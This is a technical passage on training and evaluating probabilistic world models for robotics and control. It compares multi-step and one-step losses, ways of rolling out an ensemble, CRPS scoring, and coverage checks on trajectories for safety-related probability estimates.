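Training on later steps can help when sensors are noisy. Suppose the real state follows sₜ₊₁ = θsₜ without randomness, but each measurement after the starting state s has an error with standard deviation σ. Estimating θ from the next measurement gives a variance of σ²/s². The measurement after that has the same size of error but depends on θ², which changes about 2θ times as fast as θ. For small σ, the estimate from that measurement therefore has a variance of roughly σ²/(4θ²s²), which is about 31% of the one-step variance if θ is 0.9.

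Benechehab and colleagues tested the loss on eight data sets from three simulated control tasks, with measurement noise of up to 5% of the range of the states. With noise, accuracy averaged over the next 50 steps improved on most of the data sets, often more as the noise increased. The best weights fell off quickly. With a ten-step loss, each step's weight was about half the previous one's, so the first three steps carried nearly 90% of the total. Policies benefited much less. On the one task where the researchers trained them, the gains were marginal without noise. With noise, only a version with specially tuned weights did better than one-step training, and the improvement was slight.

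Multi-step losses also take longer to compute, since each training example requires h predictions in sequence. Early in training, the later predictions are so poor that computing them is mostly a waste. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla and Thiele (2026) cut each training rollout short when an ensemble of models became too uncertain. On data from a four-legged robot, this gave comparable accuracy with roughly 72% less rollout computation.

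### Predicting distant states directly

A model can also avoid using its own predictions as inputs by learning a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The multi-step model of Asadi and colleagues has H functions, and function h takes the starting state and the first h actions and predicts the state after h steps. In a rollout, the policy uses each predicted state to choose the next action, but the model makes every prediction from the starting state. Training takes H times as much computation as for a one-step model, while a rollout takes the same amount. On three simulated control tasks with predictions up to eight steps ahead, policies trained with this model did as well as or better than those trained with a one-step model.

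Asadi and colleagues worked mainly with deterministic systems. In a random system, separate functions give a marginal distribution for each step but don't specify the joint distribution across steps. If we drew each state of the random walk independently from its correct marginal, the state would typically jump by about 10 units between step 50 and step 51, while the real walk moves by about 1. The simulated path would cross almost any threshold far too often.

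*Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single recurrent network to predict any number of steps ahead from 1 to m. The network takes a state and the k actions that followed it, and gives a probability distribution for the state after the last action. Training maximises the average log-probability of the recorded states over all k. To produce the next state in a rollout, the algorithm picks k at random, goes back to the state k − 1 steps before the current one, and predicts the next state directly from there. On average, this leaves fewer predictions between a simulated state and the last real one.

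The any-step model's error stayed close to zero on the scale of the plots over 100 steps on four data sets from simulated walking and hopping robots, while the errors of two more conventional models grew exponentially once rollouts passed a certain length. Lin and colleagues also put the any-step model into MOPO, an existing method for training policies from recorded data, and MOPO's average score on 12 data sets rose from 70.3 to 81.0.

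They warn that the model may be less effective in highly stochastic environments, and the random walk suggests why. If the model uses k = 1 or k = 2 with equal probability, the state has the right distribution at every step, but in a long rollout the average squared change from one state to the next is 3 instead of 1. The path becomes too jagged because a two-step prediction draws fresh noise for both steps and ignores the noise that produced the state in between.

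### When one-step training wins

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) determines when training for more than the next step helps in linear systems. It compares a one-step model fitted to the next state, the same kind of model fitted to the errors over H steps, and a direct predictor with separate coefficients for each number of steps ahead. All three use only the latest observation as input and are compared by their total squared error over H steps.

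If the latest observation is the full state, the model class is right, and one-step training has the lowest error once there is plenty of data. The one-step model fitted to multi-step errors has the second lowest, and the direct predictor has the highest. This is because distant targets contain the noise of all the steps in between, and the direct predictor also has many more coefficients to estimate.

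The size of the difference depends on the system. The table applies their formulas to the simplest case, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + noise. It shows the ratio of the direct predictor's excess error to the one-step model's, where excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable.

| Multiplier a | Over 5 steps | Over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.3 |

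These ratios are large, but the excess errors they compare are small. With 3,000 observations, a multiplier of 0.9 and 50 steps, the excess is about 0.3% of the total squared error for the direct predictor and 0.04% for the one-step model.

The gap closes as the multiplier approaches 1, its value for the random walk in the false-pull example. A 50-step stretch of that walk contains 50 times as much evidence about the multiplier as a single transition, but a recording has only a fiftieth as many separate stretches as transitions. A multi-step loss therefore needs about as much data as teacher forcing to reveal the pull. It can still help if the pull has another cause, such as a network that can't represent the true dynamics or a training run that stopped too early.

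When the observation is incomplete, the order reverses. With unlimited data, the direct predictor has the lowest error and one-step training the highest. The direct predictor can fit the best coefficient for each distance, while a one-step model has to use powers of a single coefficient. One-step training also fits that coefficient without accounting for its effect on later steps.

In one of their examples, a noisy sensor measures one of two quantities. Both would shrink by 10% per step on their own, but the unmeasured one keeps feeding into the measured one. Because the measured quantity therefore changes slowly, one-step training gives a multiplier of 0.99, although the system's own multiplier is 0.9. Solving the example for 20 steps ahead gives a best forecast of 0.37 times the current measurement, while the one-step model forecasts 0.80 times it. The one-step model's squared error is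 21% higher than the direct predictor's and about 5% higher than that of always forecasting the long-run average.

Simulations by Somalwar and colleagues gave the same two orderings for a nonlinear system, with 300 observations and horizons of 5 to 25 steps. In another test with partial observations, only controllers based on the direct predictor kept the system stable.

The one-step model in the misspecified examples lacks memory. Giving it a longer history would bring it close to the well-specified case, where it performs best, and it would still provide a joint distribution over the steps. The analysis measures only the squared error of single-value forecasts, so it doesn't establish which method gives the best probabilities.

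### A walking robot

Neural networks fitted to small data sets can have less regular errors than linear models. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a simulator that Li, Krause and Hutter designed for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The robot's state is represented by 45 numbers, including the body's speed and the angle, speed and torque of every joint. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands as input.

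The data were ten 20-second episodes of one simulated robot trotting on flat ground, recorded at 50 time steps per second. Singh trained some networks with teacher forcing and others on their own eight-step rollouts. Each training run held out one of five fixed pairs of episodes for testing, so every episode served as test data once.

At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, teacher forcing had 5.9 times the error of rollout training, and it was worse in all ten episodes. Teacher forcing was slightly better at predicting one step ahead on 300 short windows, but this advantage is less certain because it appeared in only six of the ten episodes.

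Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, followed the errors across horizons, with a slightly different measure of error.

| Steps ahead | Error of teacher forcing, as a multiple of rollout training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 368 | 5.0 |

After 29 steps, the teacher-forced networks were less accurate than a forecast of no change. The networks trained on rollouts did better but were still inaccurate. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, they misplaced it by 0.51 metres on average, compared with 0.84 metres for the teacher-forced networks. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

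Singh also measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a tiny difference between two rollouts grows. It was +0.61 per second for networks trained one step ahead, −0.43 for those trained on eight steps and −1.38 for those trained on 32. The negative values mean that rollout training made the networks damp their own small errors.

Damping would worry me in a model meant for safety analysis, because it could hide real excursions, as it does in the false-pull model. The robot never falls in Singh's recordings, so we can't tell from the error on held-out episodes whether the networks also damp out stumbles that would end in a fall. Strong damping isn't necessary for accuracy. The version Li, Krause and Hutter released has low errors and an exponent of +0.70, although it may have been trained on the same episodes.

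Better long rollouts didn't lead to a successful walking policy. When Singh trained policies inside the rebuilt simulators and tested them in a separate physics model, the robot fell or stood still, even when the simulator had been trained on rollouts.

Both groups of networks also used a squared-error loss, so the study didn't test teacher forcing with log loss. The choice of loss had a serious effect of its own.

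### How squared error removes the noise

The Robotic World Model's network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each part of the next state. During training, the software draws a sample μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and squares its distance from the recorded value y. Expanding the square gives

(μ − y)² + 2(μ − y)σε + σ²ε²

The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is 1, so the expected loss is

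(μ − y)² + σ²

This is smallest at σ = 0, however noisy the real system is, so a forecast with the right amount of noise always scores worse than one with the same mean and no noise.

Singh confirmed this with artificial data whose noise was known. Under this loss, the network's standard deviation was 22 times too small and did not follow changes in the real noise. Under log loss, its average was within 2% of the correct value. In the released robot model, the standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The loss would have produced a small value however random the environment was, though the model's developers had taken it as a sign of little randomness.

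Switching to log loss stopped the collapse on the robot data, but the predicted noise stayed almost the same for every input, and the forecasts were still far too confident.

The collapse ruins estimates of path-event probabilities. A collapsed model of the random walk would stay where it started and give every excursion a probability of zero. Training over a longer horizon doesn't help, because the expected squared error of a sampled state at any step includes the variance of the rollouts at that step. Models that predict only a mean, like those Benechehab and colleagues trained, add no noise to begin with, so their rollouts can't give event probabilities without another source of randomness.

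### Scoring sampled futures

A proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast distribution is the real one. It is strictly proper if only the real distribution achieves that minimum. Huszár notes that training on a strictly proper score is consistent, provided the model is flexible enough and has enough data. Log loss is strictly proper, but a developer can rarely compute the log-probability that a model gives to a state many steps ahead, because that requires averaging over all the paths in between.

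The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) needs only samples. Let X and X′ be two independent samples from the forecast, and let y be the observed value:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is lower when the samples are close to the observation. The second rewards samples for being far apart, which stops the spread from collapsing. The energy score is the same formula for vectors, with ordinary distance in place of the absolute difference.

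In the table, the real outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has the right mean.

| Forecast's standard deviation | Expected squared error of a sample | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.66 |

Squared error favours forecasts with no spread, while CRPS favours the correct spread. Subtracting a similar term, ½ E(X − X′)², from the squared error would not make it favour the correct spread. That term equals σ², so it would cancel the penalty on spread and leave (μ − y)², which does not depend on σ.

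To train with CRPS on rollouts, a developer starts at least two independent rollouts from the same recorded state. At each later step, the software compares every rollout with the recorded trajectory and with the other rollouts. Scheduled sampling and Data as Demonstrator train the model to predict the one recorded next state from a simulated state, whereas CRPS allows individual rollouts to differ from the recorded trajectory and penalises only a mismatch between their distribution and the real one.

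A long rollout also makes missing memory much more visible. For the cart's displacement after 100 steps, the memoryless model has an expected CRPS of 20.7, compared with 17.8 for the correct distribution. However, scores at single steps cover only the marginal distributions. If the aim is to predict the closest approach to a person, the developer can compute that distance for each rollout and apply CRPS to it, or apply the energy score to whole trajectories.

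Recent weather models show that training on marginals can work better than this suggests. The model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* trains on the CRPS of forecasts for each location separately, yet it captures how weather at different places is related. A single small random vector supplies the randomness for the whole globe at each step, so the model can't easily give neighbouring places unrelated noise. Its skilful 15-day, 60-step forecasts are encouraging for this kind of training, although forecasting a chaotic system over that many steps is a forgiving test.

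CRPS gives a model little incentive to predict rare events correctly. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, a forecast of q is penalised on average by only (p − q)² more than the correct forecast. If a collision has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a model that gives it zero probability is penalised by only one millionth more. Log loss penalises the same mistake without limit if the data include such a collision, which is a good reason to keep log loss in the objective.

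### Choosing an objective

| Situation | Objective to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains the full state, and the model class is adequate | Teacher forcing with log loss | Too little data |
| The sensors are noisy | Log loss with a longer history, or a weighted loss over the next few steps | A squared-error loss says nothing about the noise |
| Something constant is hidden, like the cart's drift | Log loss with a longer history | Extra noise can imitate the missing information |
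| Rollouts amplify their own errors | Log loss plus CRPS or the energy score on sampled rollouts, or derivative matching where the derivatives are known | The model may also damp real disturbances |
| Only the state at one distant time matters | A direct predictor trained with log loss | It gives no probabilities for what happens on the way |

Scheduled sampling and squared error on samples are missing from the table because both have the wrong optimum for a stochastic system.

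It is sensible to start with teacher forcing and add a rollout score only if long rollouts turn out badly. The developer should then watch the one-step log loss on held-out data, which helps distinguish the possible faults. In the false-pull example, removing the pull improves both the one-step forecasts and the rollouts. In the hidden-drift example, a model without memory can match the spread at 100 steps only by increasing its noise, which raises the one-step log loss from 1.46 to 2.12 nats. A small rise may be acceptable, as with the walking robot, where rollout training made one-step errors about a tenth larger. If the loss rises steeply, the model probably lacks information it needs, and the developer should give it a longer history before training it on more rollouts.

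## Carrying model uncertainty through a rollout

Even with a good training objective and enough history as input, a limited recording leaves uncertainty about how the system behaves. Developers often represent this model uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different random starts or different samples of the data. The members should agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. For a single step, we can pool their forecasts. In a rollout, we also have to decide which member predicts each step, and that decision can change the spread of the trajectories by a factor of three or more.

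### Four ways to roll out an ensemble

Suppose each member of a large ensemble has learned one possible drift for the cart in the hidden-drift example, perhaps because an engineer trained each member on recordings of a different cart. The members' drifts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their pooled one-step forecast has a variance of 1.09, the same as that of the model without memory. Over 100 steps, the variance depends on the rollout procedure.

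| Procedure | What happens at each step | Standard deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feed back the mean | Every member predicts from the same state, and the average prediction becomes the next state for all of them | 0.3 |
| Redraw the member | Each rollout picks a member at random and samples the next state from its forecast | 10.4 |
| Keep the member | Each rollout samples the next state from the member it picked at the start | 31.6 |
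| Match moments | The software pools the next states from all rollouts and members, fits one normal distribution to them, and draws every rollout's next state from it | 10.4 |

The real standard deviation is 31.6, so only keeping the member gets it right.

When the software feeds back the mean, the members start every step from the same state. Their predictions can then differ only by one step of drift, so their disagreement stays at 0.3 from step 1 to step 100. Adding the noise variance would raise the reported spread only to 1.04.

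In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS, a planning algorithm that uses an ensemble of neural networks. They described two forms of trajectory sampling (TS). TS1 redraws the ensemble member at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same member throughout the rollout. TS1 has since become the usual choice in model-based reinforcement learning.

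Moment matching also handles path events badly. It draws each rollout's next state from the pooled distribution, regardless of where that rollout was a step earlier, so by step 50 the simulated cart typically jumps about 10 units per step. The cart strays more than 30 units from its start at some point in about 6% of rollouts, compared with less than 1% under redrawing and at least 34% for the real cart. A variant that Chua and colleagues call distribution sampling fits a separate normal distribution for each rollout, which keeps the path connected but still redraws the drift at every step.

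On four simulated control tasks, Chua and colleagues found that the choice of procedure had only a minor effect on the rewards PETS earned, while the type of model had a much larger one. But PETS replans from the real state after every action, so errors in the spread have little time to build up. The result is therefore weak evidence about event probabilities over a thousand steps.

### What to fix and what to redraw

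A rollout must sample an unknown but fixed quantity once and keep that value for the whole trajectory, while redrawing noise at every step. The cart's drift is fixed, so redrawing it at each step incorrectly treats it as noise.

Some quantities, such as a battery's charge or the slipperiness of a floor, change slowly and need their own transition rule. If the cart's drift took a new value every 20 steps, the real standard deviation after 100 steps would be 16.7, and neither keeping one ensemble member throughout nor redrawing it at every step would reproduce that figure.

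Using the same member throughout each rollout also lets us measure noise and model uncertainty separately. In the cart example, the noise is the variance among rollouts of the same member, which is 100, and the model uncertainty is the variance between the members' average displacements, which is 900.

This separation matters when we interpret a probability. If drifts vary between carts, 34% of runs end more than 30 units from the start. If there is only one cart and nobody knows its drift, 34% is an average over what we believe, and the cart's actual long-run frequency could be very different. That frequency is 0.3% if the drift is 0, 50% if it is 0.3, and 99.9% if it is 0.6. For a safety claim about one machine, I would want to see the probability under each member as well as the average. A verifier could also require its bound to hold for every member, since the definition by Dalrymple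 and colleagues allows a world model to return a set of distributions.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble on a one-dimensional random walk and found that redrawing made the rollouts too widely spread. This seems to contradict the table, but the results are consistent because they compared the rollouts with one real system, in which noise was the only source of variation. In the cart example, redrawing gives a standard deviation of 10.4. That is slightly too wide for a single cart with a known drift, where the right value is 10, and much too narrow for a cart with an unknown drift, where it is 31.6.

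Even with the right procedure, a small ensemble can also miss rare outcomes. Chua and colleagues used five members. If one drift in a hundred leads to a collision, there is a 95% chance that none of five randomly drawn members has such a drift. The rollouts would then contain no collisions, however many we ran.

### The same rule without an ensemble

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions and has no list of members to choose from, but Hewing and colleagues describe two ways to keep one function for a whole trajectory. The exact method draws each new value of the function conditional on all the values already drawn on that trajectory, so the dynamics are nearly the same when a rollout returns to an earlier state. Its computation grows with the cube of the horizon. The approximate method represents the function as a weighted sum of simple functions and draws the weights once per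 trajectory, so its computation grows only linearly with the horizon. In their small examples, ten simple functions gave almost the same results as the exact method.

Moment matching can also follow the rule if it keeps track of how the state and the unknown fact are related. For the cart, let V be the variance of the displacement and C the covariance between displacement and drift. Both start at zero, and each step updates them as follows:

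- Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + 2Cₜ + 0.09 + 1
- Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + 0.09

After 100 steps V is 1,000, which gives the correct standard deviation of 31.6. If we leave out C, V is only 109.

Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, derive these updates for neural networks with uncertain parameters and no noise. The covariance takes a lot of memory because it has an entry for every pairing of a state variable with a network parameter. With 200 state variables and 300,000 parameters, the covariances for 100 simulated states took 48 gigabytes. When Adams and Venturi left the covariances out or reset them to zero at every step, the method substantially underestimated the spread.

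A single normal distribution also failed on the Lorenz system, where its variance became unstable after about 200 steps. Adams and Venturi therefore track many simulated states, each with its own small normal distribution. Every 20 steps or so, they replace each state with a random draw from its distribution and reset the covariances. This method closely matched a reference simulation of the Lorenz system over 500 steps, probably because chaos quickly enlarges any existing spread. It would not work for the cart, because each reset discards the link between a cart's position and its drift. With a reset every 20 steps, the standard deviation after 100 steps would be 16.7.

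The reference simulation is much simpler. It draws the network's parameters once for each trajectory and keeps them fixed throughout, just as TS∞ keeps the same ensemble member. I would use it unless computing time is very limited.

### The walking robot's ensemble

RWM-U, a follow-up to the Robotic World Model, the learned simulator of a four-legged robot, has five output heads. Each head is a small network that turns the main network's internal state into a prediction. RWM-U measures how much the heads' predictions differ and subtracts this from the reward during policy training, which discourages policies from entering unfamiliar states.

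Singh tested whether the disagreement between the heads shows how large the errors are. Singh measured one-sigma coverage, the share of outcomes that lie within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction. Coverage should be 68% if the errors are normal and the predicted standard deviation is right. The released evaluation code feeds the heads' average prediction back to all of them, and at 100 steps its coverage was 4.6%. When Singh rolled out each head on its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

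We would expect this improvement from the cart example, since feeding back the mean stops the disagreement from building up. Both figures come from 20 stretches of recording that the released model may have seen in training. Singh also didn't test the procedure RWM-U uses when training policies, which assigns one head to each simulated robot.

Coverage stayed far below 68% because the spread was already too small at the first step, before any errors could accumulate. The spread would have to be 6.6 times as large for 68% coverage one step ahead. When the mean is fed back, it would have to be 31 times as large at 100 steps and 42 times at 368. Some of the one-step shortfall could come from noise, which disagreement between the heads isn't meant to measure. The heads' own noise estimates can't make up for that shortfall, because the squared-error loss caused them to collapse.

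Disagreement was much better at ranking errors. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 would mean identical order. Part of this correlation is trivial, because error and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout. When Singh held the rollout and the number of steps fixed, the correlation fell to 0.42. Disagreement still ranked errors better than a count of steps did at every horizon of eight steps or more. It can therefore help a developer decide which predictions to distrust, but its size doesn't measure how far a prediction is from the truth.

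Singh tried the obvious repair of multiplying the spread by a different factor at each horizon, fitting the factors on nine episodes and testing them on the tenth, and repeating this for each episode. For the released model, one-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage remained too low. At 100 steps it was 84% instead of 95%, so outcomes fell outside the interval about three times as often as they should have. Very large errors were too common for a normal distribution, and rescaling the spread cannot correct that. This is a serious limitation for safety, since accidents tend to come from the tails.

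The evidence on unseen episodes is mixed. Singh applied the same repair to models trained without the test episodes, and checked each factor on one held-out piece of data at one horizon. The factors were about right on average, with 67% coverage over all the data at 100 steps, but they were often wrong in particular cases. Only 72 of the 180 checks came out calibrated.

Rescaling also corrects only the marginal distribution at each horizon. It doesn't produce new trajectories, so it can't give the probability that the robot ever tips beyond a certain angle.

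### Errors the members share

In RWM-U, the five heads share one trunk, the main part of the network that reads the history. Each member has 89% of its parameters in common with the others. If the trunk discards the evidence that a wheel is slipping or a leg is weak, no head can recover it, and all five will make the same mistake.

Singh therefore trained complete networks separately. On 20 unseen stretches of recording, with each member rolled out on its own predictions, three separate networks had 48% coverage at 100 steps, compared with 42% for five heads on a shared trunk. Separate networks have more parameters in total, so independence may not explain the whole gain. The gain was also too small to bring coverage near 68%.

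Separate networks can still share an error if none of them can represent the real system. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) calls this model inadequacy and distinguishes it from uncertainty about a model's parameters. More data makes the networks agree on the best parameters available to them, even if the resulting predictions are wrong.

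One demonstration used 5,000 noise-free points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). An ensemble of large networks fitted the curve, and its members disagreed outside the range of the data, as they should. Smaller networks could not fit the curve everywhere, and their disagreement did not show where they were wrong. A network trained with log loss to predict its own variance did reveal these errors, because predicting a larger variance where its mean prediction is poor reduces its loss.

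That variance is a useful warning, but it can mislead in a rollout. An inadequate model makes the same error every time it visits the same state, while a rollout treats the predicted variance as independent noise at each step. In the cart example, each member of an ordinary ensemble without memory, trained on pooled recordings from many carts, learns an average drift of zero and a variance of 1.09. Because the members' predictions are almost identical, keeping one member per trajectory (TS∞) gives a standard deviation of about 10.4, the same as redrawing the member at each step. TS∞ gives 31.6 only if different members represent different drifts.

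### Removing model uncertainty from the rollout

Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, tries to remove model uncertainty from the simulated states and keep only the noise. Each step works as follows:

1. Every member gives a mean and a noise variance for the next state.
2. The algorithm combines these into one best estimate of the real forecast, giving more weight to members that predict less noise.
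3. It treats the scatter of the members' means around this estimate as model error.
4. It samples a state from one randomly chosen member, then infers which real state the sample most likely corresponds to, as if the model error were measurement error.
5. It calculates how uncertain that inference is, in bits, and counts this as information lost.

The rollout stops if the loss in one step or the total loss exceeds its limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues set the one-step limit at the 99th percentile of the losses on the training data and the total limit at 100 times the 1st percentile, which allows about 100 very precise steps.

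On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution of states. Two earlier methods stopped after about ten steps and still produced more outliers. Policies trained on Infoprop's rollouts matched or outperformed those from the earlier methods on several tasks, though training was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues also tested Infoprop on a real robot that balances on a wheel. With 11 minutes of real driving data, a policy trained with Infoprop raced the robot much better than a conventional controller did.

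These results concern policy training, which needs realistic examples. A risk estimate should include the uncertainty that Infoprop removes. In the cart example, the best estimate of the drift is zero, so Infoprop's rollouts have a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps, even less than with redrawing. The stopping rule wouldn't prevent this. The members disagree by the same amount everywhere, so every step loses the same amount of information, and each rollout would run for the full 100 steps under the published settings.

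The method assumes that the combined estimate has negligible bias and that the members don't underestimate the noise. The cart example breaks the first assumption, because the estimate is off by the whole drift of whichever cart we have. The released walking-robot model would break the second, since its noise estimates collapsed.

### What stopping early costs

Zymla and Thiele's adaptive truncation also stops rollouts when the members disagree, but only during training. Its threshold is the typical disagreement at an early forecast step after a warm-up period. Zymla and Thiele don't intend the method to certify rollouts in use. Models trained with the same sequence of rollout lengths but no disagreement check were just as accurate. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them later, so the result isn't evidence that disagreement marks where a rollout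 becomes unreliable.

Singh tested this more directly by replacing the walking robot's simulated state with the recorded one whenever a warning signal became too high during a rollout. Neither disagreement nor a check that joint angles and speeds were consistent did better than making the same number of replacements on a fixed schedule.

Stopping rollouts early can leave it uncertain how often an event occurs over the full horizon. Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. Twenty contain a collision, and another 700 stop early without one. The share with a collision within 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of those 700 would have had a collision, to 7.2%, if all of them would have.

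Discarding the stopped rollouts gives 0.22%, but this estimate is right only if those rollouts were no more dangerous than the others. That is unlikely, because a robot often enters unfamiliar states after something has gone wrong.

The cautious choice is to count every stopped rollout as a failure. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this when training a safety filter, which replaces a policy's dangerous actions with safer ones. The filter learns to avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain. Their method reduced failures during training by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. It provides no rigorous guarantee, because it relies on a sample of simulated trajectories.

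Counting stopped rollouts as failures also makes the coupling bound easier to use. Let ε be the largest one-step total variation error inside the region where the model may continue. If rollouts stop as soon as they leave this region, then

P_real(collision within H steps) ≤ P_model(collision or stop within H steps) + Hε

The model now has to be accurate only inside the region, not at every state. But the bound includes every stopped rollout, and over long horizons these can make up most of it. If a rollout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping at each step, about 63% of rollouts stop within 1,000 steps, so the bound is at least that high even if the model predicts no collisions.

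Low disagreement also does not guarantee that ε is small, because the members may make the same error inside the region. An engineer has to estimate ε from real transitions there, and ε has to be as small as in the original coupling bound.

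## Checks to run on whole trajectories

The members of an ensemble can agree and still all be wrong, so a developer also has to compare the model with recorded episodes. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much data they need. The first need only recorded transitions, while the last need enough real episodes to compare two whole collections of trajectories. It makes sense to start with the checks that need less data because they often show what is wrong, but each misses faults that a later one finds.

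### One-step checks that use the history

A PIT histogram discards the order of the values, and with it much of the evidence. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* takes the PIT value of the first state, then that of the second state given the first, then that of the third given the first two, and so on. It proves that if the forecasts are right, these values are independent as well as uniform, because each is uniform whatever the earlier states were.

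The converse also holds when the state is a single continuous variable. Every trajectory corresponds to exactly one sequence of PIT values, so if these sequences are uniform and independent for every starting state, the model's trajectory distribution matches the real one. One-step forecasts on real data are therefore enough, in principle, to test the whole trajectory distribution. But dependence between PIT values can take endless forms, and one too weak to notice between two steps can dominate a hundred-step rollout.

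Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, built a practical check on this result. They simulated 8,000 returns on a financial asset with alternating calm and turbulent periods. One forecaster estimated the long-run distribution of returns from the first 4,000 values and used it to forecast each of the rest. The PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat. But the squared distances of the PIT values from their average were strongly correlated over time, because extreme returns came in clusters. A world model that averages over wet and dry floors would show the same pattern, with the robot's skids clustered in time.

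Diebold and colleagues recommend plotting the correlations of the PIT values, and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers, at many lags. The plots suggest what the forecasts are missing, whereas a formal test gives only a pass or a fail. Correlated values suggest that the forecasts have the wrong centre, and correlated squares suggest the wrong width, although these patterns don't correspond exactly to those faults.

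In the hidden-drift example, any two changes in position from the same episode share a drift, so the model's errors have a correlation of 0.09/1.09, or 0.083, at every lag. Most dependence fades as the lag grows, so a constant correlation strongly suggests that the model is missing something that stays fixed within each episode. With 100-step episodes, a tester who looks only at neighbouring steps needs about 15 episodes for a good chance of detecting the correlation. The tester has to subtract the average over all episodes before computing it. Subtracting each episode's own average, as time-series software often does, removes both the drift and the correlation.

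The errors should also be unrelated to the current state. To check this, the tester subtracts the forecast mean from each outcome and fits a line relating the difference to the state. In the false-pull example, the true slope is 0.01. A 400-step episode with an average amount of movement gives a standard error of about 0.0035, so the t-value (the slope divided by its standard error) is near 3. Walks that stay close to zero give a smaller t-value, but ten episodes together give one of about 9. A coverage test needs about 70,000 transitions, or 175 episodes, for an 80% chance of finding the same fault. With 37,000 transitions, where the expected shortfall reaches two standard errors, the chance is about half.

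Each check is poor at detecting the fault in the other example. A cart's position contains almost no information about its drift, so the regression does not reveal the hidden-drift model's fault. The false-pull model's errors have a correlation of only about 0.03 at any one lag, which takes more than 20 episodes to detect.

The squared errors are also worth regressing on the state, action and step number, since the noise may be too small in some places and too large in others. A linear regression can miss a curved relationship that a small network trained to predict the errors from the history may find. For a state with several components, Diebold and colleagues compute each component's PIT value given the components before it. The components can go in any order, and different orders can reveal different faults.

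### Coverage at every horizon

In the next check, the tester runs the model forward from each recorded starting state and notes, at each number of steps ahead, whether the real outcome lies within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean. The error-to-spread ratio, which is the average absolute error divided by the average predicted standard deviation, is also useful. It is 0.80 for a normal forecast with the correct standard deviation.

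This table gives the expected results for the two examples, assuming that the cart's drift stays constant for all 400 steps.

| Steps ahead | Hidden drift: coverage | Hidden drift: error-to-spread | False pull: coverage | False pull: error-to-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.80 | 68% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.05 | 66% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 26% | 2.42 | 49% | 1.21 |
| 400 | 14% | 4.65 | 28% | 2.25 |

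Both models start at the correct values and then get steadily worse, which suggests either missing memory or an error that accumulates. If the values are already wrong at one step, the one-step forecasts need fixing first. Singh's walking-robot ensembles had an error-to-spread ratio of 3.8 at one step on unseen episodes.

Coverage needs to be checked at more than one horizon, because a model can have the right coverage at one and the wrong coverage at another. With its noise variance raised to 10, the memoryless cart model has exactly the right coverage at 100 steps, but at ten steps its one-sigma intervals contain 98% of outcomes. Singh's curves average over all steps up to each horizon, which can make a late failure look smaller, so I would plot each step separately. I would also show the width of the intervals on the same plot, because a model that always forecasts the long-run distribution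 has perfect coverage at every horizon.

Some models generate several steps at once. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, counts the horizon in calls to the model because errors feed back once per call. A 1,000-step task needs at most 125 calls if the model generates eight steps at a time. According to the benchmark's documentation, a limit on calls doesn't show how long rollouts stay reliable.

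For yes-or-no outcomes, the tester can group forecasts by predicted probability and compare each group's predictions with how often the outcome occurred. The average gap is the expected calibration error. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* compares free-running rollouts with predictions restarted from the patient's observed state. The restarted predictions serve as a reference, so any additional error comes from the rollout. As mentioned earlier, the error grew with rollout length, even though the researchers had rescaled the probabilities using separate validation data.

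### Coverage of the whole path

Suppose a model gives an interval for the robot's position at each of 100 steps, and each interval has exactly 99% coverage. By the same calculation as for visits to an unsafe region, the robot stays inside all 100 intervals with probability 37% if misses at different steps are independent, 81% if they come in runs of five steps on average, and 99% only if every path that misses one interval misses them all. Someone who sees the intervals drawn on a map could make the dangerous mistake of reading them as a corridor with a 99% chance of containing the whole path.

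Perez-Diaz and colleagues explain how to build a band for the whole path from rollouts:

1. At each step, compute the centre and the spread of the rollouts.
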